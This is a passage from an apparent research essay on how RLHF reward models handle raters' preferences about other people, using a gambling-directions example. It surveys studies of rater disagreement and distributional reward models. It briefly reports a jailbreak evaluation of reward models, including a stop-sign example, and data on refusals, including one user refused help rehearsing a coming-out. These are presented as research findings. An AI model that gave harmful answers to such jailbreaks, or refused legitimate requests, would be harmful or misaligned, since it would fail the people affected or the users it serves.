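Attachments are another reason to count some preferences about other people. A father choosing between two answers to his daughter's question about an eating disorder has a personal stake in the choice, because his life will go worse if hers does. Ng would count his distress, and Harsanyi would let his concern count towards his own utility, though not towards society's. But most raters have no such tie to the users whose questions they read, so attachments can't justify giving full weight to all their preferences about other people.

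Sen and Williams point out that a person's desire for something could be necessary for it to matter morally without determining how much it matters. Society could then count what people want for others, but give it less weight than what they want for themselves. One difficulty Sen and Williams see is that if any desire is enough to qualify something as valuable, it could be highly valuable while someone faintly wanted it and worthless as soon as they stopped.

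### Norms instead of a sum

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI developers shouldn't try to add up people's preferences, and they reject the assumption that a system for many people should maximize those combined preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, often without a single scale for comparing the values. Expected utility theory can check whether someone's preferences are consistent, but a sadist's preferences can be consistent too, so the theory can't determine which preferences are morally acceptable.

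Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat a preference as evidence of the values and reasons behind it. When an objector chooses the refusal, his choice is a reason to ask what worries him. If he fears that gamblers will fall into debt, others can examine that fear, and even gamblers may share it. If he simply dislikes gamblers, that gives them no reason to accept the refusal. This view therefore doesn't require a special rule to exclude hostile preferences, which should fail because the people they target would never agree to act on them.

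The paper proposes aligning each AI system with norms that suit its social role and that all relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. Different systems can follow different norms, because people use AI for different purposes. An assistant run by a debt charity might refuse every request for gambling directions, while a travel guide might answer them. A general-purpose assistant might help adults find legal venues unless they had asked it not to. With a single score for all three, either the objectors or the own-users would have to prevail in every system.

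Negotiation can also produce answers the raters never saw. For example, own-users and objectors might both accept directions with a short note on setting a spending limit.

A preferentist, someone who thinks preferences are the proper basis for alignment, can reply that somebody has to prefer one norm to another. Harsanyi's own theory already bases norms on preferences. He was a rule utilitarian, so he evaluated general rules instead of single acts. He asked which rule would best satisfy people's preferences if everyone knew about it and could plan around it. A rule that let people break promises whenever doing so would do slightly more good would make promises too uncertain to rely on. Similarly, people could rely less on an assistant whose willingness to answer depended on a fresh vote about each question. Harsanyi also held that people value free personal choice in itself, which gives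 a preferentist a reason to favour rules that leave users alone.

The reply is right that preferences have to enter somewhere, but it also readmits the preferences that Harsanyi, Dworkin and Ng tried to exclude, because a preference about which norm an assistant should follow with everyone is a preference about other people. If a negotiation admitted only people's preferences about themselves, deferrers and objectors would have nothing to contribute, and nobody could speak for children.

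The effect of preferences about other people depends on the decision procedure. When labels are pooled, 45 people who object to others using something can outvote 30 who want to use it themselves, and the objectors don't have to give a reason. In a negotiation that requires everyone's agreement, the 30 can refuse, so the objectors have to offer them something. Requiring unanimity protects minorities from nosy majorities, but it also lets a small group block a norm that nearly everyone else needs.

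Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for it. The outcome would depend largely on who took part and on what the system did if they couldn't agree. The objectors would have little reason to compromise if the system refused gambling questions in the meantime, and neither would the own-users if it gave directions.

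## What does disagreement between raters reveal?

A developer would have to find preferences about other people before it could exclude them or ask raters to justify them. The obvious place to start is pairs of answers that divide the raters. If all raters applied the same standard to the same facts and made no mistakes, they would choose the same answer. When they split, something other than the prompt and the answers must have affected their choices. It may have been a view about how strangers should live, but it could have been many other things.

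### Why raters disagree

Raters sometimes click the wrong button, skim the instructions or overlook a false claim. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish such errors from "human label variation", or legitimate differences between people. In one example, 100 people judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a statement that technological advances generally do. Eighty-two said that it follows, 17 that it might or might not be true, and one that it contradicts the statement. They disagreed because they saw the relation between electronics and technological advances in general differently, not because they were careless. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separating error from legitimate variation is still difficult in practice, even when raters explain their choices.

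In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Community Alignment, studied why raters disagree, using two datasets that preserve each rater's choice. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, and a pair could have more than one cause.

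| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

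An example of a vague prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One answer described the server's virtues, while the other imitated its command line. Raters disagreed about safety when a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said there were none, and the other listed some.

Nosy preferences are most likely to appear in the rows on safety and refusals. The choice between gambling directions and a refusal would fall under "one answer complies, the other refuses", which accounts for only about one contested pair in 20. Disagreements about length are mostly a matter of taste, although a rater might choose the longer answer because she thinks strangers need the detail. A developer who treated every split as a conflict over how other people should live would misread most of them, because they are about matters of style such as formatting.

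The samples were small. The researchers developed the categories on 100 contested pairs from each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more from each to test their agreement, which was moderate. They worked from the text of the prompts and answers. None of their categories covers raters who understood the instructions differently or judged on behalf of different people, and neither cause would be easy to spot by reading two answers.

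### Lasting and fleeting disagreement

Raters can split 45 to 55 even if they all hold the same view. Each might be torn and choose the directions (A) 45% of the time. The same split could also arise if 45% of raters would always choose A and 55% would always choose the refusal (B). Anonymous labels would look the same in both cases, but asking each rater twice would distinguish them.

| | Fixed views | Everyone torn |
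|---|---|---|
| Chance that two different raters disagree | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Chance that one rater's two labels disagree | 0% | 49.5% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) turn this comparison into a general method in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. They score a choice of A as +1 and B as −1, then take each rater's long-run average. The variance of these averages across raters, τ, measures persistent disagreement. The gap between the two percentages in each column equals τ/2, so τ is 0.99 if views are fixed and 0 if everyone is torn.

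A third possibility is that many raters have no preference but the interface makes them choose. A "neither" option can distinguish these raters from raters who are torn between the options, which repeated labels alone can't do. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeated labels and a "neither" option to measure persistent disagreement and the share of missing preferences together.

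They tested the method only on synthetic data. It assumes that a rater's second label depends on her views rather than her memory of the first, so a rater who repeated herself from memory would seem more certain than she was. Still, Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney experiment that inconsistency is common enough to be worth measuring.

Repeated labels would remove some of the noise but wouldn't isolate preferences about other people. Raters who always want directions for their own use and objectors who always want a refusal both contribute to persistent disagreement.

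### A distribution of scores

Most developers who want to study disagreement can't compare different raters' choices on the same pair. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets either have one rater per pair or merge several raters' choices into one label. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning alongside their theorem about Borda count. It is a method for finding signs of disagreement in the pattern of choices across many pairs.

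The method replaces an answer's single score with a distribution of scores. In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model gives each answer an average score, m, and a spread, s, and assumes that raters' scores follow a bell curve. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. As in a standard reward model, the training penalty is −log of the chosen answer's predicted probability. If two answers are one point apart on average, the formula predicts that 92% of raters will choose the better one when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

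Suppose an excellent answer beats a poor one 95% of the time, and a divisive answer beats the poor one 60% of the time and loses to the excellent one 60% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores that match both 60% results put the excellent answer 0.81 points above the poor one, which implies that it would win 69% of their comparisons instead of 95%. The mean-and-variance model can match all three results by putting the divisive answer halfway between the other two and giving it a large variance.

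This spread is meant to represent differences in hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited labels. A second version of the method, the categorical model, replaces each answer's bell curve with a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores.

To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a statistic from regression:

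r² = V / (V + W)

V is the variance of the answers' average scores, and W is the average variance within each answer's score distribution. So r² is the share of the variation in scores that the answer explains. If V is 3 and W is 1, r² is 0.75, and the method attributes the other quarter to hidden context.

### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's early dataset, in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. When a developer combines the two halves, the criterion used for each pair becomes hidden context.

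At first the criterion could be guessed from the prompts, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful answers. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The researchers then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and calculated r².

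| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² fell when the researchers combined the labels, as it should if the method can detect a hidden conflict between criteria. But the two versions gave very different values for the same labels, so r² is better for comparing datasets than for measuring disagreement in absolute terms. The lower value for harmlessness might mean that people differ more about harm than about helpfulness, or that the harmlessness labels were noisier.

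The researchers also tested whether the distributions could make a reward model safer. They collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. They scored each answer first by the average of its distribution, and then by its low end, the point with only 1% of the distribution below it. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with human raters about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

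| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring answers by the low end of the categorical model's scores worked best, rating the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the standard model. Helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%, two points below the standard model's, but using the categorical model's average gave the same accuracy, so scoring by the low end didn't cause the drop. The averages did worse than the standard model on jailbreaks, so the whole improvement came from using the low end.

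One jailbreak asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher average score than the refusal, probably because it was more helpful. Its scores also had a wider spread, since helpfulness and harmlessness conflict here, and their low end was below the refusal's.

This was an early result on a small test, where the improvement from 25.1% to 13.4% amounts to 22 pairs. The conflict between the criteria was partly artificial, and the researchers tested reward models but did not use them to train a chatbot.

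Scoring by the low end could also give more power to nosy preferences. Suppose a user asks for directions to a gay bar, and 95 of 100 raters score the directions 5, while the other five, who disapprove of gay bars, score them −10. All 100 score a refusal 1. The directions have the higher average, 4.25 against 1, but their low end is −10, so the refusal wins and the five raters effectively have a veto. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that methods designed for diverse preferences are non-plural if they still reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

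Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend a more modest use of the method, which is to find the answers with the widest spreads so that developers can read them. A person could then at least ask why five raters hated the directions.

### Later tests on real disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested the original mean-and-variance training penalty on rater disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The method was barely better than chance at identifying strongly contested pairs, scoring 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It was also poor at predicting which answer raters chose, with accuracies of 53.3% and 57.4%, compared with 66.3% and 68.3% for a standard Bradley-Terry model.

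They got better results by changing the training to use ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, and to account for a rater's tendency to give similar answers similar scores. The resulting model predicted choices about as well as the standard one and scored 0.615 and 0.582 at finding contested pairs. On HelpSteer2, where raters had scored each answer from 1 to 5, a model that predicted the whole distribution of those ratings reached 0.648. That is an improvement, but the model would still miss many contested pairs.

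Standard reward models did slightly worse than chance at the same task, because they tended to score one answer much higher whether or not raters agreed. One model trained to predict average ratings on HelpSteer2 scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 points apart when most raters called the pair a tie.

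The distributional models were more useful for finding extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues used one to rank the prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests for testing language models, and read the 50 that it rated most divisive. In 42% of them, some answers complied and others refused, compared with 4–5% in the earlier samples of contested pairs. In all of those cases, the language model that WildBench uses as a judge preferred the answer that complied. Looking for the most divisive prompts may therefore lead a developer to the kind of dispute in which nosy preferences matter, while replacing human raters with AI feedback could hide such a dispute without resolving it.

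Part of the difficulty is that comparisons can't determine how large a spread really is. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Doubling everything also leaves r² unchanged. But because raters only compare answers to the same prompt, the labels would fit equally well if the averages and spreads doubled for only some prompts. That would change r², and could change which prompts seemed most divisive.

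Their solution is to collect two rough quality labels for each answer, which record whether it passes a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of raters' scores for an answer pass the low bar while 50% pass the high one. If the scores follow a bell curve, their average must be 1 and their spread about 1. Fang and colleagues report better results than other methods on four datasets with split preferences. But in their experiments, the quality labels came from other reward models or language models acting as judges, so the measured spreads depended partly on machine judgments of quality.

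A single bell curve also misrepresents raters who split into two opposing camps. If half love an answer and half hate it, the curve puts many raters in the middle when none are there. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human disagreement often forms clusters or opposite poles, and proposes a model whose distributions can have several peaks. Its distributions had several peaks more often when an answer divided raters more sharply.

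### What people say they want

Raters' own words can show what a spread of scores leaves out. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses statements that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote for the PRISM dataset. Participants imagined telling an AI system how it should always behave, and wrote two to five sentences about the traits they wanted and the content they didn't want to see.

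One researcher read all the statements and recorded which values each person wanted, rejected or had mixed feelings about, using a list of values the team had adapted from an existing one. A second person independently coded 10% of the statements, and a language model coded all of them. Agreement between the two human coders was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the percentages don't mean much.

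Truthfulness was the most popular value, with 49% of participants asking for it. No other value reached 25%. To find contested values, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale took the smaller of the numbers for and against and divided it by all mentions. Six values stood out, but three of them had 12 mentions or fewer. The two contested values with the most support were these:

| Value | Participants who mentioned it | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
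|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails on content | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

The last three columns give shares of the participants who mentioned the value. Most participants mentioned neither value, but the question asked for whatever came to mind, so leaving a value out doesn't imply that they didn't care about it.

Some statements clearly show whom a preference is about. One participant wanted answers in line with their own religious views, which is self-regarding. Another wrote "Don't help terrorists", which is nosy in the narrow sense, even if it is reasonable. The dispute over guardrails involves both kinds of preference. Some people wanted limits to protect children or prevent violence, while one participant had wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent and was refused.

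Many participants also distinguished between how an AI system should behave by default and what it should do on request. For instance, some thought it should not sound human unless the user asked. People who want a warmer companion could ask for one under that rule, but if raters had to choose between a warm answer and a cold one, the two groups' labels would conflict.

Agreement could also be misleading, because people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular claims they thought others were suppressing. In a separate check of 50 PRISM conversations, the researchers found two in which the user chose the answer with the most factual mistakes. A person's choices may therefore be a poor guide even to a value they readily state.

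The study didn't classify statements by whether they concerned the participant or other people, so it can't show how common nosy preferences are. The sample was also less global than the number of countries suggests, with little coverage of Africa, South America and much of Asia.

### Disagreement about oneself and about others

Suppose three groups of 100 raters each split 45 to 55 between gambling directions and a refusal. The first is the mixed group from the original example. The second is all gamblers, 45 of whom want directions while 55 are trying to quit. The third is all people who never gamble, with 45 deferrers and 55 objectors. The gamblers disagree only about what they want for themselves, and the non-gamblers only about what other people should get, but the labels are the same. A distributional model trained on those labels would therefore produce the same spread for all three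 groups. Asking everyone twice wouldn't distinguish the groups either if all the raters have settled views.

Raters can also all share a preference about other people. Suppose a user asks how to find the new address of a former partner who has cut off contact, and all 100 raters choose the refusal. They may all be thinking of the former partner, but there is no disagreement to detect. There is also none to detect when the two answers are too similar to divide the raters, a common problem that the work on Community Alignment documented.

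Few people would want to discount the raters' concern for the former partner, but raters can also agree on a harmful preference. If a company recruited all its raters from a community where everyone thinks women shouldn't travel alone, they might all choose an answer that talks a woman out of a solo trip, and the spread would be close to zero. The spread would grow if the company hired some women who travel alone, even though none of the original raters had changed their minds.

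## Can a rater's reasons be recovered from the labels?

Suppose a developer wants to know how many of its 100 gambling labels express a preference about other people. In the original example, 60 do, from the 45 objectors and 15 deferrers. In the group made up only of gamblers, with 45 own-users and 55 quitters, none do. Both groups produce the same labels, 45 for the directions (A) and 55 for the refusal (B).

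### What pooled labels leave open

A method that works only from the pooled labels must give the same estimate for both populations. An estimate of 60% is right for the original population and wrong by 60 points for the other. An estimate of 30% is wrong by 30 points for both, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error. More labels don't help. With a million labels in the same proportions, the developer would know the split almost exactly, but the other-regarding share could still be either 60% or zero.

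Saravanan and colleagues prove more generally that if two populations produce the same anonymous labels, any test for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

They also calculate how many raters could have had no preference. One would expect a 45 to 55 split if ten raters firmly wanted the refusal and the other 90 chose at random, since about 45 of the 90 would pick each answer. So the labels don't even show that most raters had a preference, let alone whom it was about.

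Real datasets contain many prompts, and the pattern across them can make one explanation more believable. If most labels also favoured refusals on prompts about alcohol, horoscopes and motorbikes, the raters would probably not all be quitters, because few people are trying to give up all four. But that conclusion depends on what the developer already believes about people, because any set of labels could in principle have come from raters who wanted every chosen answer for themselves.

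### Rater identities and repeated labels

If the developer records who made each label, it can compare one rater's choices across prompts. A rater who chooses the refusal for every vice is more likely to be an objector than a quitter, but one who chooses it only for gambling could be either. The developer could also use facts from outside the dataset, the most useful here being whether the rater gambles.

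Anonymous labels can't show which answer has the highest average utility. Knowing which labels came from the same rater also helps with this problem. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide raters into types by how much they favour each answer. With a second label from each rater, a developer can partly correct DPO for the differences between types. The correction still doesn't reveal motives, because raters who favour the answers to the same degree belong to the same type whatever their reasons.

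Saravanan and colleagues suggest a rule for developers who have collected repeated labels and offered a "neither" option. If many raters have no view, the developer should ask for more information. If most have a view but settled disagreement is high, the developer should personalize the system, and otherwise average out the noise. The rule recommends personalizing for a group of own-users and quitters, which makes sense because each rater can then get the answer they want. It also recommends personalizing for a group of deferrers and objectors, but a personal setting that refuses an objector's own gambling questions doesn't help him, because he never asks any.

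Some labels may have no reasons behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot, especially about values. When they removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers from two datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer should therefore check that a rater's choice is stable before trying to explain it.

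### Asking two questions

The most direct way to learn whom a preference is about is to ask the rater. A developer could ask every rater two questions, "Which answer do you want when you ask?" and "Which answer should another adult get?", and let them say that they have no stake or no view.

| Group | Raters | For yourself | For another adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-users | 30 | A | A |
| Quitters | 10 | B | No view |
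| Objectors | 45 | No stake | B |
| Deferrers | 15 | No stake | A |
| Total | 100 | 30 A, 10 B, 60 no stake | 45 A, 45 B, 10 no view |

The question about oneself distinguishes this population from one of 45 own-users and 55 quitters, in which everyone has a stake and people would split 45 to 55. It also shows that people who would use the answer favor directions three to one. The second question shows that views about what others should get are evenly divided.

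The tie depends on the table's assumption that own-users want other adults to have the directions too. If they had no view about others, the answers to the question about others would be 15 for the directions and 45 for the refusal. Even when an own-user gives the same answer to both questions, the developer can't tell which preference her original label was based on, since both favoured A.

The question about others also groups deferrers with raters who think gambling is good for people. A follow-up question about an adult who has asked to be turned away would separate the two groups, because deferrers would switch to preferring the refusal.

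All this assumes that raters don't project their own wishes onto other people. People overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing an advertising board. Both those who agreed and those who refused expected most other students to make the same choice they had.

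In the gambling example, the ten quitters might assume that everyone who asks is struggling as they are and choose the refusal for other adults. The refusal would then win 55 to 45 instead of tying. Own-users with no real view about strangers might choose A for them out of habit, which would turn a 45 to 15 majority for the refusal into a tie. Some raters may make the opposite mistake and assume that others are less like them than they are. In Jhaver and Zhang's survey on content moderation, people thought that others were much more easily influenced than themselves.

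A developer could look for projection by also asking raters to predict what others will choose. The *SP-Rank* dataset (2026) contains 1,152 people's rankings of options in geography, film and painting, along with their predictions of how others would vote. If quitters predicted that most people who ask about gambling want a refusal, the developer could compare this with the actual 10 in 40. Own-users would probably predict more demand for directions than quitters did, but that alone wouldn't prove anyone wrong, because a person's own wishes are some evidence of what others want. Predictions can also differ from wishes, since an objector may know that most gamblers want directions.

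Raters also have to answer the question they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a question's wording could change people's choices while the rewards stayed the same. Participants compared short stretches of a simple driving game in which each move subtracted a point, a coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. They could judge a stretch by the points the vehicle collected or by how good its decisions were, and these standards sometimes favoured different stretches. Changing only the question moved choices towards the intended standard, though the effect was significant in only some settings. Training people to use a standard worked better, but in a follow-up experiment trained participants failed to follow one of the standards on a new task, perhaps because they were tired. The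 experiment supports asking raters two separate questions, but game routes are very different from chatbot answers, so raters might not keep the questions apart.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people overrode their own judgment because they believed their responses would train an AI system and wanted to teach it certain norms. A rater who knows her labels will train a model may therefore answer with other people's interests in mind, even when the question is about herself.

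OpenAI's CoVal project, which collected a personal ranking and a ranking for the world, comes close to the two-question design. One record in its dataset on Hugging Face is about whether people should stop eating beef. The participant called two answers unacceptable because they "impose a certain opinion on how to tackle this question". Explaining their personal ranking, the participant praised an answer for clearly stating what influences people's decisions about beef. Neither comment mentions what the participant eats or wants to eat. People asked for a personal ranking evidently don't always give self-regarding reasons for it.

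### Written reasons

Developers can also ask raters to explain each choice. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons made by over 6,400 people. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and each wrote 10 to 50 words to justify their choice.

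However, the dataset is a poor place to look for nosy preferences. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers, including harmful and illegal ones. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Suppose five raters compared a refusal with gambling directions and gave ratings of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The method would average the last three and record that the directions were better. The two raters who preferred the refusal would have no effect on the overall rating. Excluding them is sensible if they overlooked something, but the same method would also remove objectors whenever they were in the minority.

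Even when a rater's reason is sincere, it may be unclear whom it is about. "Gambling ruins lives" could come from someone who quit gambling and is thinking of his own debts, or from someone who objects to gambling and is thinking of strangers. Raters may also write about a standard in their instructions, such as accuracy or clarity, because the developer asked them to judge it. Asking raters directly whom they had in mind would help.

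People's explanations can also be wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 people noticed none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The justification page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

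Some justifications for swapped answers still matched the original choice, so participants hadn't always lost track of their reasons. The swap was also hard to spot because the page showed only one answer and no label. People with strong convictions might notice more often. Wu reports that in earlier experiments on moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes. A rater who objects to giving directions to a casino would probably notice if the page showed them as his choice. For closer choices, the rater may have thought of the written reason afterwards. That reason can suggest a motive worth checking with another question, but it can't establish the motive.

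### Allocation games

Experimental economists study concern for others by observing how people divide money. In a dictator game, one player decides how much a passive stranger gets. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a version by Charness and Rabin in which the player chooses between two splits, Left and Right. This resembles a rater's choice between two answers, except that the researcher knows exactly what each person gains or loses.

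Suppose that Left gives the player $10 and the stranger nothing, while Right gives the player $8 and the stranger $6. If the player values the stranger's money at *a* times her own, she will choose Right when

8 + 6a > 10

or when *a* is above one third. Her choices between other splits would narrow down the value of *a*.

The same approach can reveal spite. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes a game called Joy of Destruction, in which two players each receive $10 and may pay $1 to burn $5 of the other's money. On the simple formula above, burning is worthwhile only if

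9 + 5a > 10 + 10a

which requires *a* to be below −0.2. The essay reports that when Sebastian Prediger and colleagues studied pastoralists in southern Namibia, 40% of those from poor grazing land burned their partner's money, compared with about 23% of those from better land. Spite is therefore common enough in some settings to matter, and it seems to depend on people's circumstances. The percentages can't be applied to paid raters elsewhere.

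The formula itself may give the wrong motive for a choice. According to *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), giving alone is an unreliable sign of altruism, because people may also give out of discomfort at having more than someone else. Varying the payoffs can distinguish these motives. If a stranger already has more money, an altruist may still give up $1 so that the stranger gains $3, but someone who only dislikes being ahead has no reason to. Burning a partner's money is also ambiguous, since a player may do it because she expects her partner to burn hers.

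A developer could have its raters play such games and check whether the spiteful ones chose refusals more often. But the weight a person gives to a stranger's money is weak evidence of how they think strangers should live. An objector might both oppose gambling and give generously in a dictator game because he doesn't want people to end up poor.

A closer test would give each rater $10 and let them pay $1 to stop a stranger from receiving gambling directions. Own-users and quitters would have no self-regarding reason to pay, since what the stranger reads doesn't affect them, but some objectors might pay. Raising the price would also show how strongly they felt, which an ordinary label doesn't record, although richer raters could pay more without feeling more strongly.

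### Readable features of preference data

Researchers can also look for patterns in existing datasets. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes in plain language what raters favour.

1. The method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, re-expresses each difference using a few features from a fixed set. Movva and colleagues used 32 features for each dataset, of which about four were active for a typical pair.
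3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "refuses user's request".
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

Across seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting labels, on average. Movva and colleagues also used a language model to compare the features with 5,000 of the raters' written explanations from Community Alignment. At least one of the pair's active features matched 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

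The results on refusals are the most relevant to gambling. On LMArena, a website where people vote between answers to their own prompts, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's early dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. Voters on LMArena may have wanted what they asked for, whereas many of Anthropic's workers wrote harmful requests to test the model and had no use for the answers. This contrast would be expected if people tolerate refusals less when they have a personal stake. But the two datasets also had different raters, instructions and prompts, and the clue about motive comes from knowing how each dataset was made, not from the features.

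Raters can dislike the same feature for different reasons. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The raters may have found such advice useless to themselves, or they may have thought other people shouldn't be lectured about the environment. Movva and colleagues doubt that the raters were hostile to environmental concerns, since 75% described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, they concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. They also caution that the features are correlated with raters' choices but may not have caused them.

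The method finds features in the answers alone, because adding the prompt did not improve its predictions. This makes it less suited to finding preferences about other people, since the prompt often shows who would be affected. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to compress preference data into written principles. It might produce the principle "choose the answer that declines to help with gambling", but both objectors and quitters follow that principle.

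### Probing a trained reward model

A researcher could have a reward model score any number of versions of an answer, changing only who gains or loses. Suppose a user asks for advice on selling a used car. Advice that makes no difference to anyone scores 0. Advice that earns the user an extra $100 at no cost to anyone else scores 1.0, and advice that earns the user the same $100 but costs the buyer $80 scores 0.6. The user's gain is then worth 0.01 points per dollar and the buyer's loss 0.005, so a dollar lost by the buyer counts half as much as a dollar gained by the user. The researcher could repeat the test with a friend, a stranger or a member of an unpopular group as the buyer. The answers would have to match in length, tone and honesty, since those affect scores too.

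Such a test would show what the reward model favours, but not the raters' motives. The original population and the one made up of own-users and quitters produce the same gambling labels. Training the same base model in the same way on either set would produce the same reward model, so no probe could reveal which population produced its labels. The weight on the user is also ambiguous. The user is usually a stranger to the rater, so raters may favour answers that benefit users because they imagine being the user or because they wish strangers well.

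Some of a reward model's social attitudes may come from pretraining rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models that anyone can download, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The ten highest-scoring words for each Gemma-based model included, on average, five about relationships and none about achievement or independence. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

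The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models from each base on identical preference data. So if a probe showed that a reward model put weight on strangers, a researcher would need a comparison to learn where that weight came from. One could train two reward models from the same base on labels from different groups of raters and see whether the weight differed.

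Standard accuracy tests cannot replace this kind of probe, because a minority of labels can evidently change what a reward model favours with little effect on its accuracy. When Wu randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of training pairs, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but its preference reversed on about 11% of pairs.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks language models to divide $100 with another player. Some versions of the prompt describe the model as generous or egoistic, and another gives the other player only 25 cents for every dollar the model gives up. A researcher could adapt this test to a reward model by comparing its scores for each possible split. Repeating the comparison with the 25-cent rule would help show whether the reward model responds to the other player's benefit or only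 to generous-sounding numbers.

No published study appears to have measured how much weight a deployed reward model gives to people other than the user. The work by Christian and colleagues is the closest, but a high score for the word "friends" doesn't show whether a reward model would score a response higher for sparing a friend a large loss at the expense of a smaller loss to the user. Outsiders could run the car-sale test on downloadable reward models now, but only the developers of leading commercial assistants could run it on theirs, because those reward models aren't public.

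## Can preferences about other people be given less weight?

A developer could give less weight to the objectors' disapproval of gambling at any of four stages: before the raters choose, when deciding which labels to keep, while training the reward model, or when combining several scores into one.

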